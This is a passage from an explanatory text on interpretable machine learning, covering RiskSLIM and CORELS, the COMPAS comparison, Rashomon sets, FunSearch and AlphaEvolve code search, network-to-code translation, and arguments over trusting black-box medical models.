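Doctors often use a different kind of readable model, which adds up points. The CHADS2 score for stroke risk gives one point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A total of 0 means a risk of 1.9 per cent, and a total of 6 means 18.2 per cent. A panel of experts chose those items and points. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) describes an algorithm, RiskSLIM, that chooses items and points from data.

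RiskSLIM also penalizes size, measured as the number of items that receive points. It replaces the plain error rate with a measure that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. A forecast of 90 per cent for something that does not happen adds a penalty of 2.30, compared with 0.92 for a forecast of 60 per cent. The points must be small whole numbers, for example between −5 and 5.

Whole-number weights make a score easy to add up by hand but make a good score hard to find. Rounding the weights from an ordinary statistical method can remove items that matter. For example, weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 1.3 round to 0, 0 and 1, so the first two items drop out of the score. Trying every combination is impractical, since 20 items with 11 possible weights each allow about 7 × 10^20 scores.

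RiskSLIM relies on its error measure curving upward, so that a straight line that just touches the curve at one point never rises above it. Several such lines together form a floor under the curve. Because the floor is made of straight pieces, its lowest point is much easier to find than the curve's. A toy case with one weight, w, shows how this leads to a proof. The error measure is (w − 1.4)², the penalty for size is ignored, and w must be a whole number from −5 to 5. Each round adds one line, then finds the whole number at which the floor is lowest.

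| Line touches the curve at | Floor is lowest at | Height of floor there | True loss there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −12.04 | 12.96 |
| 5 | 2 | −3.64 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.84 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

After the fourth line, the lowest point of the floor is 0.16, so no allowed weight can have a smaller loss. The weight 1 has a loss of exactly 0.16. The search has therefore proved that 1 is the best weight by computing the loss at four of the eleven possible weights.

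This plain method stalls when there are many items, because each added line makes the next floor harder to search. On an artificial problem with 50,000 cases and 20 variables, it stalled in its 86th round. RiskSLIM splits the possible scores into regions, drops each region whose floor is already too high, and adds a line only when a region's lowest point falls on whole numbers. On the same problem, RiskSLIM came within 10 per cent of the best total in nine minutes and reached the best score in just under four hours. Ustun and Rudin report that it takes minutes on many real datasets.

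A proof that a score is optimal can help a hospital work out why the score predicts badly. If the hospital insists on at most five items and the score is proven to be the best that meets its requirements, then those requirements are the cause of the poor predictions. The hospital can then relax one requirement and see how much the predictions improve.

### Three rules against COMPAS

The readable arrest model described earlier came from CORELS, which found it in records from Broward County, Florida. Written out as a rule list, it is:

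1. If the person is 18 to 20 years old and male, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

(The last line is the default and does not count as a rule.) A reader can see at once that the list predicts that a man of 20 with no record will offend, but not once he turns 21. A lawyer could point this out to a judge. The judge can also see that the list ignores how serious the current charge is. According to Rudin, COMPAS ignores it too, but many judges may not know this. They are supposed to combine the COMPAS score with the facts of the case, which is hard without knowing which facts the score already includes.

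Angelino and colleagues tested lists almost identical to this one on 6,907 people who had received a COMPAS score in 2013 or 2014. They divided the records into ten parts, built each list from nine of them, and tested it on the tenth. They counted a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of arrest.

| | Rule lists from CORELS | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | age, sex, prior offences | more than 130 items |
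| Mean accuracy on held-out records | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Variation between the ten parts (standard deviation) | 1.8 points | 1.9 points |
| Who can see the formula | anyone | the company that owns it |

The half-point difference is much smaller than the variation between parts, so the two predictors are tied, and both are weak. About 46 per cent of these people reoffended by the study's definition, so always predicting "no arrest" would have been right 54 per cent of the time.

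The number of inputs matters because people fill in the COMPAS form by hand. Rudin supposes that they get each item wrong 1 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 items will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130), compared with about 3 per cent of forms with three items. Not every mistake changes a score, but Rudin reports that typing errors have sometimes decided whether a person got bail. Errors also occur with short forms. Angelino and colleagues mention a public risk score with only nine factors that officials miscalculated in serious criminal cases.

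Readability did not make the predictions fair. Both COMPAS and the rule lists wrongly predicted an arrest more often for Black people than for white people. In these records, Black defendants tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 past crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. Because the lists use only age, sex and past crimes, people can see where the difference comes from and argue about whether a court should use those facts.

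The COMPAS case is weaker evidence about unreadable programs than its fame suggests. Experts designed COMPAS rather than finding it by search, and Rudin says its documentation indicates that people could read the formula if the company published it. The tie therefore shows that a court could do without a secret formula, not that it could do without a complicated one. The comparison also gives the rule lists an advantage, since CORELS was trained and tested on records from the same county. A less quoted part of the same study provides better evidence. Several standard machine-learning methods, including random forests (which combine many decision trees and are hard to read), did no better than the rule lists on these data.

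### Why a readable model might exist

Recidivism could be a lucky case. Rudin offers a general reason to expect others, based on what researchers call the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters describe the same crimes in incompatible ways. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed the title for the common situation in which very different models fit the same data about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the set formally:

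R(F, θ) = all models f in F for which L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ

Here F is the model class, L(f) is the error of model f on the training data, f* is the model in F with the lowest error, and θ (theta) is a margin that a person chooses. If the best model is wrong on 33 per cent of cases and θ is 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every model in F that is wrong on at most 34 per cent.

Rudin argues that a finite dataset cannot single out one model, so many models may come close to the best in accuracy. If there are many such models and their predictions vary, she reasons, simpler functions can probably approximate some of them well. Those simpler functions would then also come close to the best, and some of them would be readable.

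The word "probably" is Rudin's own, and she does not prove this step. A set of accurate models can be very large without containing a simple one. For example, there are countless ways to change an accurate million-weight network's answers slightly in a few rare cases, and each gives another accurate model that is as hard to read as the first. Rudin therefore asks for models with diverse predictions as well as a large number of them, but even this does not guarantee that one of them is simple.

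The 2019 paper proves this step under added assumptions. Roughly, if models from a simpler class can approximate those of the larger class closely enough, then a sufficiently large Rashomon set must include a simple model. A real dataset may not meet these assumptions. The paper also suggests a quick test, which is to run several standard methods and compare their scores. If they all do about equally well, the Rashomon set may be large and a search for a readable model may be worthwhile. Similar scores are only a hint, since the methods could also all fail in the same way.

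For some readable classes, people can now look at the set directly. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) extends CORELS to return every rule list within the margin, not only the best one. An expert could then choose the list that makes most sense to her. Rudin would likewise let experts choose among good decision trees. People often complain that a small change in the data can produce a completely different tree, and she thinks this instability may be a sign that many good trees exist.

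In later theoretical work, *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that large Rashomon sets are so common because outcomes depend partly on chance. For example, whether someone is arrested within two years depends partly on things the data don't record, such as whether they find a job. Suppose a model is wrong for 10 per cent of people, and chance then flips 20 per cent of the outcomes. The model is now wrong for 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26 per cent of people. The variance of its errors (the error rate times one minus the error rate) rises from 0.09 to about 0.19, so its score on a sample of people becomes a less reliable guide to its true accuracy. In the paper's bound on the gap between that score and the true accuracy, the main term grows with the square root of the variance, so here it increases by about 46 per cent if nothing else changes.

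When a model does worse on held-back records than on its training data, analysts respond by choosing a simpler class of models, such as shallower decision trees. The simpler class has a larger Rashomon ratio, the fraction of its models that belong to the Rashomon set. Semenova and colleagues found this in 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions. If a large share of the models in the simpler class are good, the analyst has a better chance of finding a good one that is simpler still.

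A large ratio shows only that many simple models come close to the best simple model, not to the best model of any kind, and it may rise merely because the class got smaller. The evidence that simple models match complicated ones comes from the analyst's own test, in which the simpler class did at least as well on new records. The theory explains why a readable model often does as well as a complicated one on noisy data about people, but someone still has to check each case. It gives no reason to expect a readable option where chance plays little part. A readable method for sorting integers exists, for example, but not because of noise.

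### Two possible mandates

Rudin proposes two rules for governments to consider. The first would bar anyone from deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if "there exists an interpretable model with the same level of performance". The second, which she calls weaker, would require organisations that introduce black boxes to "report the accuracy of interpretable modeling methods".

Neither rule bans unreadable programs. The first rule allows a black box if nothing readable does as well, whereas Flint would refuse to deploy his sorting network however well it scored. Rudin says that in years of work on health care, criminal justice, energy and credit she has not found a high-stakes problem that needed a black box, but she accepts that one could exist. She also approves of using black boxes during research to learn how accurate a model can be.

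The first rule applies only if an equally accurate readable model exists, but a company that never looks for one will not find one, and no company can prove that none exists anywhere. CORELS can prove that none exists within one class of rule lists, but a point score might still succeed where every short list fails. The rule would work best if outsiders could search too, and a company had to withdraw its product when a rival or a university published an equally accurate readable model. Rudin suggests treating the sale of a black box in such circumstances as a form of false advertising. Regulators would also have to define how close two models' accuracy must be to count as the same. In Broward County, accuracy varied by nearly two points from one part of the data to another, so the outcome of a rule based on a half-point difference would depend on chance.

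The second rule avoids these difficulties, since it requires only an attempt and a published number. But the attempt could be half-hearted. Rudin complains that machine-learning researchers often poorly tune the methods they compare with their own, so that their own look better, and a company with a product to sell would have the same motive. She expects fear of criticism to discourage this. That seems plausible where outsiders can get the data and repeat the comparison, but doubtful where the data are private.

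### Who would pay for readable models

Readable models take more work. Somebody who knows the field has to decide what counts as readable there and which columns belong in the table, and many organisations employ nobody with the training. One of Rudin's medical collaborators spent months adding, removing and rounding items to build a point score by hand before RiskSLIM helped him. Rudin replies that in high-stakes work an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model. *Search versus design* partly supports her, because once researchers have written a good search algorithm for readable models, everyone can reuse it. But the work that requires knowledge of the field has to be repeated for each new field, because a definition of readability that suits credit records is no help with X-rays.

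Rudin thinks only policy can overcome the obstacle of lost profit. A company that charges for each COMPAS score could hardly charge for three rules that fit on a card. She also describes BreezoMeter, whose secret model supplied Google with air-quality ratings during the California wildfires of 2018. The model rated the air as good when other models showed it was dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars, and outsiders could not learn why. Yet Rudin admits that BreezoMeter might never have developed its technology if it had been forced to reveal its models, and that too broad a mandate could keep companies out of work that benefits society. She suggests paying developers a lump sum for a readable model and then releasing it to the public. That could work for publicly funded courts and hospitals, though someone would have to decide in advance which models were worth buying.

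Companies also defend secrecy by arguing that people would game a published formula. Rudin answers that a formula people can game was probably badly designed. If a credit score measured creditworthiness properly, the only way to raise the score would be to become more creditworthy. This argument works for inputs such as debt, which a person can reduce. It is less convincing for fraud detection, where an offender who knows the rules can change methods without becoming more honest.

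### Is a short model an understandable one?

Flint accepts most of Rudin's case but makes two criticisms. One, described earlier, is that a complicated model with an accurate manual might serve as well as a simple one. Rudin partly supports this with her example of a lender's model made of hundreds of separate grounds for refusal, such as "at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades". The whole model would fill pages, but a rejected applicant needs to see only the ground that applied to her, which is the real reason for the refusal. This helps the applicant more than the regulator, who would still have to read all the pages. Flint's manual would have to help both, and he offers no method for producing one.

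Flint also argues that simplicity is a poor measure of what people understand, because they rely on concepts they already have. He would measure a model by the length of its shortest description in the reader's concepts. The penalty λ × size does not depend on the reader. A rule about age adds the same penalty as a rule about a laboratory value that only a specialist recognises, so CORELS may return a list of three rules that a judge cannot use.

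This criticism of the objective is fair, but it applies less to Rudin's wider view, since she holds that every field needs its own definition of readability. For photographs, she describes networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training pictures. Such a network labels a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because its head resembles one stored example and its throat another, and the weighted similarities add up to the decision. Bird-watchers give one another the same kind of reason, and the explanation describes a step the network really performs. Rudin reports that these networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from. But Flint points out that the early layers, which turn the picture into the features being compared, remain opaque. A person can see that the network matched one throat with another without knowing which features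 made them similar.

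## The view that the search should return source code

Rule lists and point scores suit decisions that depend on a few columns of a table. For more complex problems, such as constructing a mathematical object or assigning jobs to the machines in a data centre, some researchers would search for programs in an ordinary language such as Python. People can then read the winning program line by line, run it on any input and correct it by hand. A search can produce such code directly, or it can train a neural network first and then translate the network into code.

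### FunSearch and the cap set problem

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023), searches for code directly. A language model proposes code, and an ordinary program runs each proposal and gives it a score. The search optimizes this score.

Their main test concerns points whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of such points in which no three add up to zero in every coordinate, where sums go back to 0 on reaching 3. The points (0,0), (0,1) and (0,2) add up to (0,3), which counts as (0,0), so a cap set cannot contain all three. In two dimensions the largest cap set has four points, for example (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, and nobody knows the size of the largest cap set.

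The researchers wrote most of the program themselves. It gives every point a priority, goes through the points from the highest priority to the lowest, and adds each one unless it would complete a forbidden trio. They left only the priority function to the search, which began with a function that gives every point the same priority. Each round has five steps:

1. The system picks two stored functions, favouring high scores and short code.
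2. It puts them into a prompt, the worse one first, followed by the empty heading of a third.
3. The language model writes the third function.
4. The scorer runs the whole program with the new function and counts the points in the resulting cap set. It rejects functions that crash, take too long or produce an invalid set.
5. The system stores the new function with its score.

The language model never changes. The system keeps several separate populations of functions, periodically deletes the worse half of the populations, and restarts each deleted population with a copy of a good function from a surviving one. The published results took about a million proposals.

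FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions. The previous record was 496, according to *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), a philosophy paper. Anyone can check the new record without trusting the language model or reading the code. Any two points determine the third point that would complete a forbidden trio, and 512 points form 130,816 pairs, so a laptop can quickly confirm that none of those third points is in the set.

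Reading the code also helped researchers improve the search. On a related problem, FunSearch wrote a program that slightly raised the known lower limit on how fast cap sets grow with the number of dimensions, from 2.2180 to 2.2184. (Roughly, each added dimension multiplies the size of the largest cap set by at least this number.) Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that the program treated the coordinates in a highly symmetric way, a pattern that a bare list of 512 points would have been much less likely to reveal. They restricted the search to symmetric solutions, which left far fewer candidates to try, and it soon found much larger sets. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the result as the largest improvement in that limit in 20 years. *X-evolve* (2025), a successor that also builds on the symmetry, raised the limit to 2.2203.

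The search could have succeeded without the language model understanding any of this. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) classes the method as a form of enumerative search, which generates candidates and tests them. Later repetitions are weaker evidence than the original because newer language models may have been trained on the record-breaking program, as *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025) warns.

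### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* applies the same loop to larger programs. FunSearch changed one Python function of up to 20 lines, whereas Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report that AlphaEvolve changes whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any programming language. It uses stronger language models than FunSearch and needs thousands of proposals instead of millions. In each round, it prompts the models with a parent program, other good programs and their scores, and the models propose edits. It applies the edits and scores the result, usually on easy tests first to drop bad candidates early.

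Users can also have a language model grade qualities that are hard to put into a formula, such as simplicity, and add the grade to the program's score. This resembles Rudin's penalty for length, but uses a model's judgement instead of a count of rules. Christiano's worry about searching for explanations applies here too, since a search that rewards apparent simplicity may favour code that looks simpler than it is.

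The best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64, and one that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve found the new method indirectly, by evolving a program that searches for multiplication methods. It improved that program through 15 successive changes, adding random noise in several places and rewriting the measure of error.

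Many of the added lines came with comments, such as one saying that some noise should help with exploration. The program and its explanation did develop together, as Flint wanted, but the scorer rewarded only low numbers of multiplications and never tested whether a comment was true. That doesn't matter for this result, because anyone can expand the 48 products and confirm that they give the right answer, however odd the program that found them is.

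### The scheduling rule in Google's data centres

Google also put code from AlphaEvolve to work in its data centres, where a system called Borg assigns computing jobs to machines. A machine that runs out of memory while it still has free processors cannot accept more jobs, so those processors sit idle. Novikov and colleagues wanted a rule that would leave fewer resources stranded in this way. For each job and each machine with room for it, the rule that AlphaEvolve found computes:

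c = processors the job needs ÷ processors free on the machine

m = memory the job needs ÷ memory free on the machine

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Borg prefers the machine with the highest score, though it weighs other objectives as well. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory:

| Machine | Free processors | Free memory | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.00 |
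| B | 8 | 10 GB | 0.25 | 0.8 | −4.56 |
| C | 20 | 80 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.20 |

Machine B scores worst because the job would take most of its memory and leave six processors sharing only 2 gigabytes. The terms m/c and c/m cause this, since their sum is smallest when c and m are equal. The terms c and m give better scores to machines with plenty of room, so C scores better than A although both are balanced.

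A person who reads the rule can therefore predict its behaviour in cases nobody has tested. For example, a job that requested no processors would make the rule divide by zero and fail, so engineers must make sure no such job reaches it. The reader still has to be careful, because the published code calls the first quantity "cpu_residual", which suggests the share left over, when it is the share the job would use.

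Reading the rule does not show why it saves resources. Standard packing methods reward a tight fit, as *Learning Virtual Machine Scheduling in Cloud Computing through Language Agents* (2025) notes, whereas this rule favours emptier machines. Whether that helps depends on the mix of jobs and machines. To check that it did, Google's engineers scored candidates in a simulator built from past workloads and tested the winner on recent workloads that the search had not used. They then deployed it everywhere. Measurements after deployment agreed with the simulator, and on average the rule recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources. By May 2025 it had been in use for over a year, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

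Novikov and colleagues say they chose AlphaEvolve over deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network by trial and error to do the scheduling, because the code performed better and offered "interpretability, debuggability, predictability, and ease of deployment". They give no figures for the comparison. Since the readable rule also performed better, the case does not show how much performance Google would have given up for readability. Google also does not insist on simple formulas throughout Borg. Google Research's *Solving virtual machine puzzles* describes another Borg scoring function that uses a model's predictions of how long each virtual machine will run.

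### Checking code without trusting its author

An unreadable language model writes the code in both systems. This would matter a great deal if people had to take the model's word for what the code does, but they can examine the code with the model switched off. AlphaEvolve's users at Google also limited what the search could damage:

| Program | What the search could change | What protected the results | Reported gain |
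|---|---|---|---|
| Borg scheduler | the ranking of suitable machines | Borg had already excluded machines that could not run the job | 0.7% of computing resources |
| Matrix multiplication for training Gemini, Google's language model | how to cut large tables into blocks | the arithmetic stayed the same | 23% faster; 1% less training time |
| Arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips | the circuit's source code | chip designers verified that it still computed the same function | removal of unnecessary bits |
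| FlashAttention, a core step in language models | code that a compiler had generated | tests on random inputs, then confirmation by experts for all possible inputs | 32% faster |

In the first two cases, a bad rule could waste time or capacity but could not produce a wrong answer. In the other two, an error could produce a wrong answer, so people checked the finished code. The standard was precise, because the new version had to do exactly what the old one did. A seven-line rule or a single circuit is also small enough for people to examine closely, unlike a large machine-written codebase.

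These examples come from one company's account of its own product. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), a survey, compares several systems that score candidates in simulators or test programs, and finds reports of production use only for AlphaEvolve. Others can at least repeat the method with open-source successors. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve among them, and *CodeEvolve* (2025) introduces another, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

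### From a trained network to Python

The second route starts with a neural network that already performs the task. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a system that automatically translates small networks into Python. The networks read a list one item at a time and carry some numbers, the hidden state, from each item to the next.

MIPS first looks for the smallest network that makes no mistakes on the task. It then removes arbitrary features of the weights, including changes of scale like those that made the exclusive-or network hard to read. Next it looks for a pattern in the hidden states. For example, if a hidden number takes only the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, MIPS can rewrite them as 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5, plus 0.2, because all the gaps are multiples of 1.5. The network is evidently storing whole numbers. Finally, MIPS searches for the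 simplest formulas that produce the same whole numbers, or the same yes/no values, at each step.

A neural network trained to add binary numbers had hidden states in four tight clusters, which MIPS represented as two yes/no values. The resulting program uses the method children learn for ordinary addition, working through the columns from right to left. In each column, it takes the two digits and the carry, writes a 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and carries a 1 if at least two are. For 11 + 01 (3 + 1), it writes 0 and carries 1 in both columns, then writes the final 1, which gives 100 (4). Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs, to show that the program adds any binary numbers correctly, including those outside the test set. They got this assurance by replacing the neural network with code, and Flint wanted the same kind of assurance for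 his sorting network.

The researchers dropped any task that their networks failed to learn perfectly, then tried MIPS on the remaining 62. It solved 32. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest language model, solved 30 when it had to write code from examples, and MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not. This comparison is now old. MIPS failed on some tasks because the networks' internal values were too noisy, and on others because the networks stored information in continuous quantities that did not correspond to whole numbers.

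One of the successes shows that short code can be obscure. The task was to report the sum of the last five numbers in a list. Without the step that tidies the weights, MIPS produced a program that starts with the values 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0, and contains lines such as:

next_b = b − c − d − e + x + 480

The program is correct, but few people would guess what it does. With the tidying step, the same line becomes "next_b = a". The program now stores the last five numbers, shifts each one place when a new number arrives, and adds them up. Both versions keep five values and update each once per step, so a penalty on the number of lines would hardly distinguish them. FunSearch's record program also became clearer only after Romera-Paredes and colleagues simplified it by hand.

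### Decision trees from learned schedulers

Researchers have also extracted readable programs from control policies, which choose one action after another. *Interpretable Modeling of Deep Reinforcement Learning Driven Scheduling* (2024) starts with a neural network that schedules jobs on a supercomputer. The method records what the network does in many situations and trains a decision tree to make the same choices. In tests on logs of real workloads, the tree scheduled about as well as the network.

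People also use this technique to produce after-the-fact explanations, and the tree may likewise disagree with the network in some cases. But if the operators run the tree instead of the network, Rudin's objection to unfaithful explanations no longer applies, because the tree is the program that makes the decisions. They must then test the tree itself, because one different choice early in the day can lead to a queue of jobs that the network never faced, where the tree has no example to copy.

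People can also repair a decision tree. *Learning Interpretable Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (2024) reports that simple hand-written rules beat a learned scheduler in some cases, and that the network was hard to retrain for those cases. The researchers extracted trees from the network's behaviour and patched them by hand. They report that the resulting scheduler finished jobs faster than the best existing methods.

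A more recent system, *GDLNN* (Jeon and Park, 2025), puts only part of the job into code. It classifies molecules and other structures made of linked parts. Its search finds short programs that each test for one pattern of links, and a neural network classifies each structure from the test results. On one set of enzymes, this combination was right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a method that used only such programs. On another dataset, both were right every time. People can read each test, but they still need an after-the-fact explanation of how the network used the results.

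### Could machines do the designing?

Flint wants to automate design itself, which goes further than a search that happens to return code. He points out that engineers designed aeroplanes, railways and microwaves without searching blindly for something that scored well, and he sees no reason to treat search as the only way to make sophisticated systems. Automated design would only have to produce the things that machine learning now produces, not everything that human designers can.

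In an exchange that predates FunSearch, Christiano replied that search was badly outperforming design in AI. He thought "design" might mean little more than finding some way to do the job, and he saw no record of competitive AI designs that people could build on. Another commenter said that very smart people in the field had long tried to do without search, and had done poorly until they adopted it on a very large scale. Flint largely agreed that this described recent decades, with exceptions such as the self-driving cars of the time, whose makers had designed much of the software and used search for parts of it.

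Christiano did see one reason for optimism, that AI systems might become the designers and let design benefit from large amounts of computing power. Language models that write and revise code have partly achieved this. But FunSearch and AlphaEvolve still select programs by their scores, and people supply much of the design, including the scorer and often the structure around the code that the search may change. Even if a machine designed every line, a well-understood program that learns from what it reads could still acquire knowledge that nobody wrote into it, in a form that people may be unable to read.

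### Problems that code search does not reach

This approach depends on an automatic scorer. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve therefore cannot handle tasks that require manual experiments. For example, no program can tell within minutes whether a new drug works in patients. Even in mathematics, a good scorer takes work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering constraints they had not stated and adjusting the scoring until it led to valid solutions. Readable code helps people improve the scorer, because they can sometimes see from the code that a program exploits a gap in the scoring.

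Size is a harder limit. Nobody knows of a source program that does what a large language model does, apart from code that runs the model's weights. The networks in the MIPS experiments carried at most 81 numbers from one step to the next, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. Some researchers train networks with most weights at zero, hoping to leave people less to read, but this still produces a network rather than source code.

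People are now using code search to help build more of these networks. Nawalgaria, a product manager at Google, reports that AlphaEvolve became generally available to the company's cloud customers in July 2026. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes how the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of a large neural network. In another case, AlphaEvolve helped a neural network find workable solutions to over 88 per cent of electricity-grid problems, up from 14 per cent. Engineers can read the code that AlphaEvolve changed in such projects, but the trained networks are as unreadable as before.

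## The view that measured performance is enough

Sometimes nobody can find a rule list or source program that does a job as well as a neural network. People can still measure how often the network is right, and some philosophers and legal scholars think careful measurement can justify deploying it, even for high-stakes decisions. They take most of their examples from medicine, where doctors have long relied on treatments nobody could explain.

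The philosopher Alex John London writes in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that when a person and a program can do the same task, people must be ready to use whichever is more accurate and reliable. He points to decades of work by psychologists such as Paul Meehl and Robyn Dawes, who argued that simple algorithms often beat clinicians at specific diagnoses and predictions. Yet professionals overestimate their own ability at these tasks. This research is a reason to trust measurements over experts' confidence, but it doesn't favour unreadable programs in particular, because the algorithms it studied were simple.

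### Treatments that worked before anyone could explain them

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century and still aren't sure why it works. London argues that engineers can explain a bridge because they know most of the causes that affect it. Doctors know much less about the causes of disease, so demanding explanations from them would rule out treatments that help. He borrows Aristotle's example of a person who has learned from experience that chicken is healthy, and who does more good than a theorist who knows only that lean meat is healthy.

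Treatments based on convincing explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and retinol to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them, but stopped early because these people were developing lung cancer and dying more often than the comparison group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although researchers usually have a theory of why each should work.

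These cases show that a plausible theory is no substitute for a trial. They are weaker evidence against reading programs, because the surgeons were wrong about the body, while someone who reads a three-rule list can understand everything it does. But they may still misunderstand why a rule predicts well. London discusses a neural network that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma than for other pneumonia patients. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept more of them alive. London says the network was right about who would die under the care hospitals usually gave, and that people would go wrong only if they used it to decide who needed care. People could easily make the same mistake with a readable rule that lowered the predicted risk for patients with asthma.

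### What people would have to measure

London would not accept a high score on stored records as enough. He wants regulators to approve a program only for the tasks it has been tested on, just as they approve a drug for particular illnesses. He thinks developers should test the program on data from several settings to find out where it becomes inaccurate, then compare it with ordinary care in a trial that tracks patients' outcomes. Hospitals should keep checking it once it is in use.

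Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, explain why evidence of this kind could justify trust. On their account, which they call computational reliabilism, a person may believe a program's result if the process that produced it usually gives trustworthy results. They imagine a program that calculates doses of chemotherapy. A hospital that could not read it could still look at four kinds of evidence:

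- how closely its doses match known solutions and experimental data
- whether the doses depend on an arbitrary choice in how its makers built the model
- how well similar methods of building and running programs have worked in the past
- what cancer specialists think of its results

Durán and Jongsma doubt that a second program, built to explain the first, would add much. If people can't check the explanation against the original program, they have to take the explanation on trust too. This objection doesn't apply to a short rule list that makes the decisions itself. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that Durán and Jongsma say trust does not require transparency but elsewhere call transparency necessary.

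A doctor who has a reliable prediction must still decide what to do. Suppose a program reliably detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Two doctors who both want to keep the baby safe might act differently. One gives antibiotics at once, while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Durán and Jongsma conclude that doctors must still weigh the options with the patient or family, however good the program is.

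### A trade-off over 10,000 patients

London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless people have some assurance that other benefits offset the loss of accuracy. Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 patients, of whom 500 have a disease. An unreadable program finds 460 of them, while the best readable program anyone has found finds 440. Both raise the same number of false alarms, and doctors act on every result, so using the readable program means missing 20 more patients who have the disease.

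If the hospital chooses the readable program, it misses 20 more sick people in every 10,000 it screens. Rudin might reply that a better readable program probably exists, but the hospital has to choose between the two it has.

The readable program can still be the better choice if it is less likely to go into use with a serious fault. Suppose each program has a 20 per cent chance of containing a fault that the tests did not reveal, such as a reliance on some feature of images from an old scanner. The fault would make the program miss 150 more cases per 10,000 patients. The expected number of additional missed cases is then 0.2 × 150 = 30 per 10,000 patients for each program. Although nobody can find the fault by reading the unreadable program, someone who reads the readable one may find the fault and correct it before the hospital starts using the program.

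| Chance that a reader finds the fault | Expected missed cases, unreadable program | Expected missed cases, readable program |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70 | 90 |
| 50% | 70 | 75 |
| 67% | 70 | 70 |
| 80% | 70 | 66 |
| 100% | 70 | 60 |

The readable program wins if readers catch more than two-thirds of such faults. In general, it wins when

(chance of a hidden fault) × (cases the fault would cause the program to miss) × (chance that a reader finds it) > 20

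If the chance of a hidden fault were 10 per cent, the left-hand side would be at most 15, and the unreadable program would be better even if readers caught every fault.

How long a fault lasts matters too. The unreadable program's better accuracy helps each new group of patients, whereas a fault does harm only until someone notices it. Suppose the hospital screens 100,000 people and readers catch 80 per cent of faults. If monitoring reveals any remaining fault after the first 10,000 patients, the expected totals are 430 missed cases for the unreadable program and 606 for the readable one. If nobody ever notices the fault, the totals are 700 and 660. London's argument therefore depends heavily on the checks he wants after deployment.

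The hospital can measure the gap of 20 cases directly, but it can only estimate the chance that its tests missed a fault, and the record of similar programs may give some idea of it. Two people who agree about everything else will choose different programs if one puts that chance at 2 per cent and the other at 30 per cent.

### Requiring an explanation

A hospital might try to avoid this choice by adding an after-the-fact explanation to the unreadable program. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) argues that regulators should not require such explanations. They may misrepresent how the program works, giving doctors what the paper calls "ersatz understanding", the feeling that they understand the program when they do not.

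Babic and colleagues also warn that changing a few pixels in an image can produce a very different explanation, which gives a doctor good reason to doubt it. An investigator who relied on these explanations after an accident could be misled about the cause. Requiring explanations would also have drawbacks, since a simple explanation can make doctors overconfident and developers might have to give up accurate models that are hard to approximate. They expect this loss to be largest for images and genetic data, and they accept that simple models may do just as well on short patient records.

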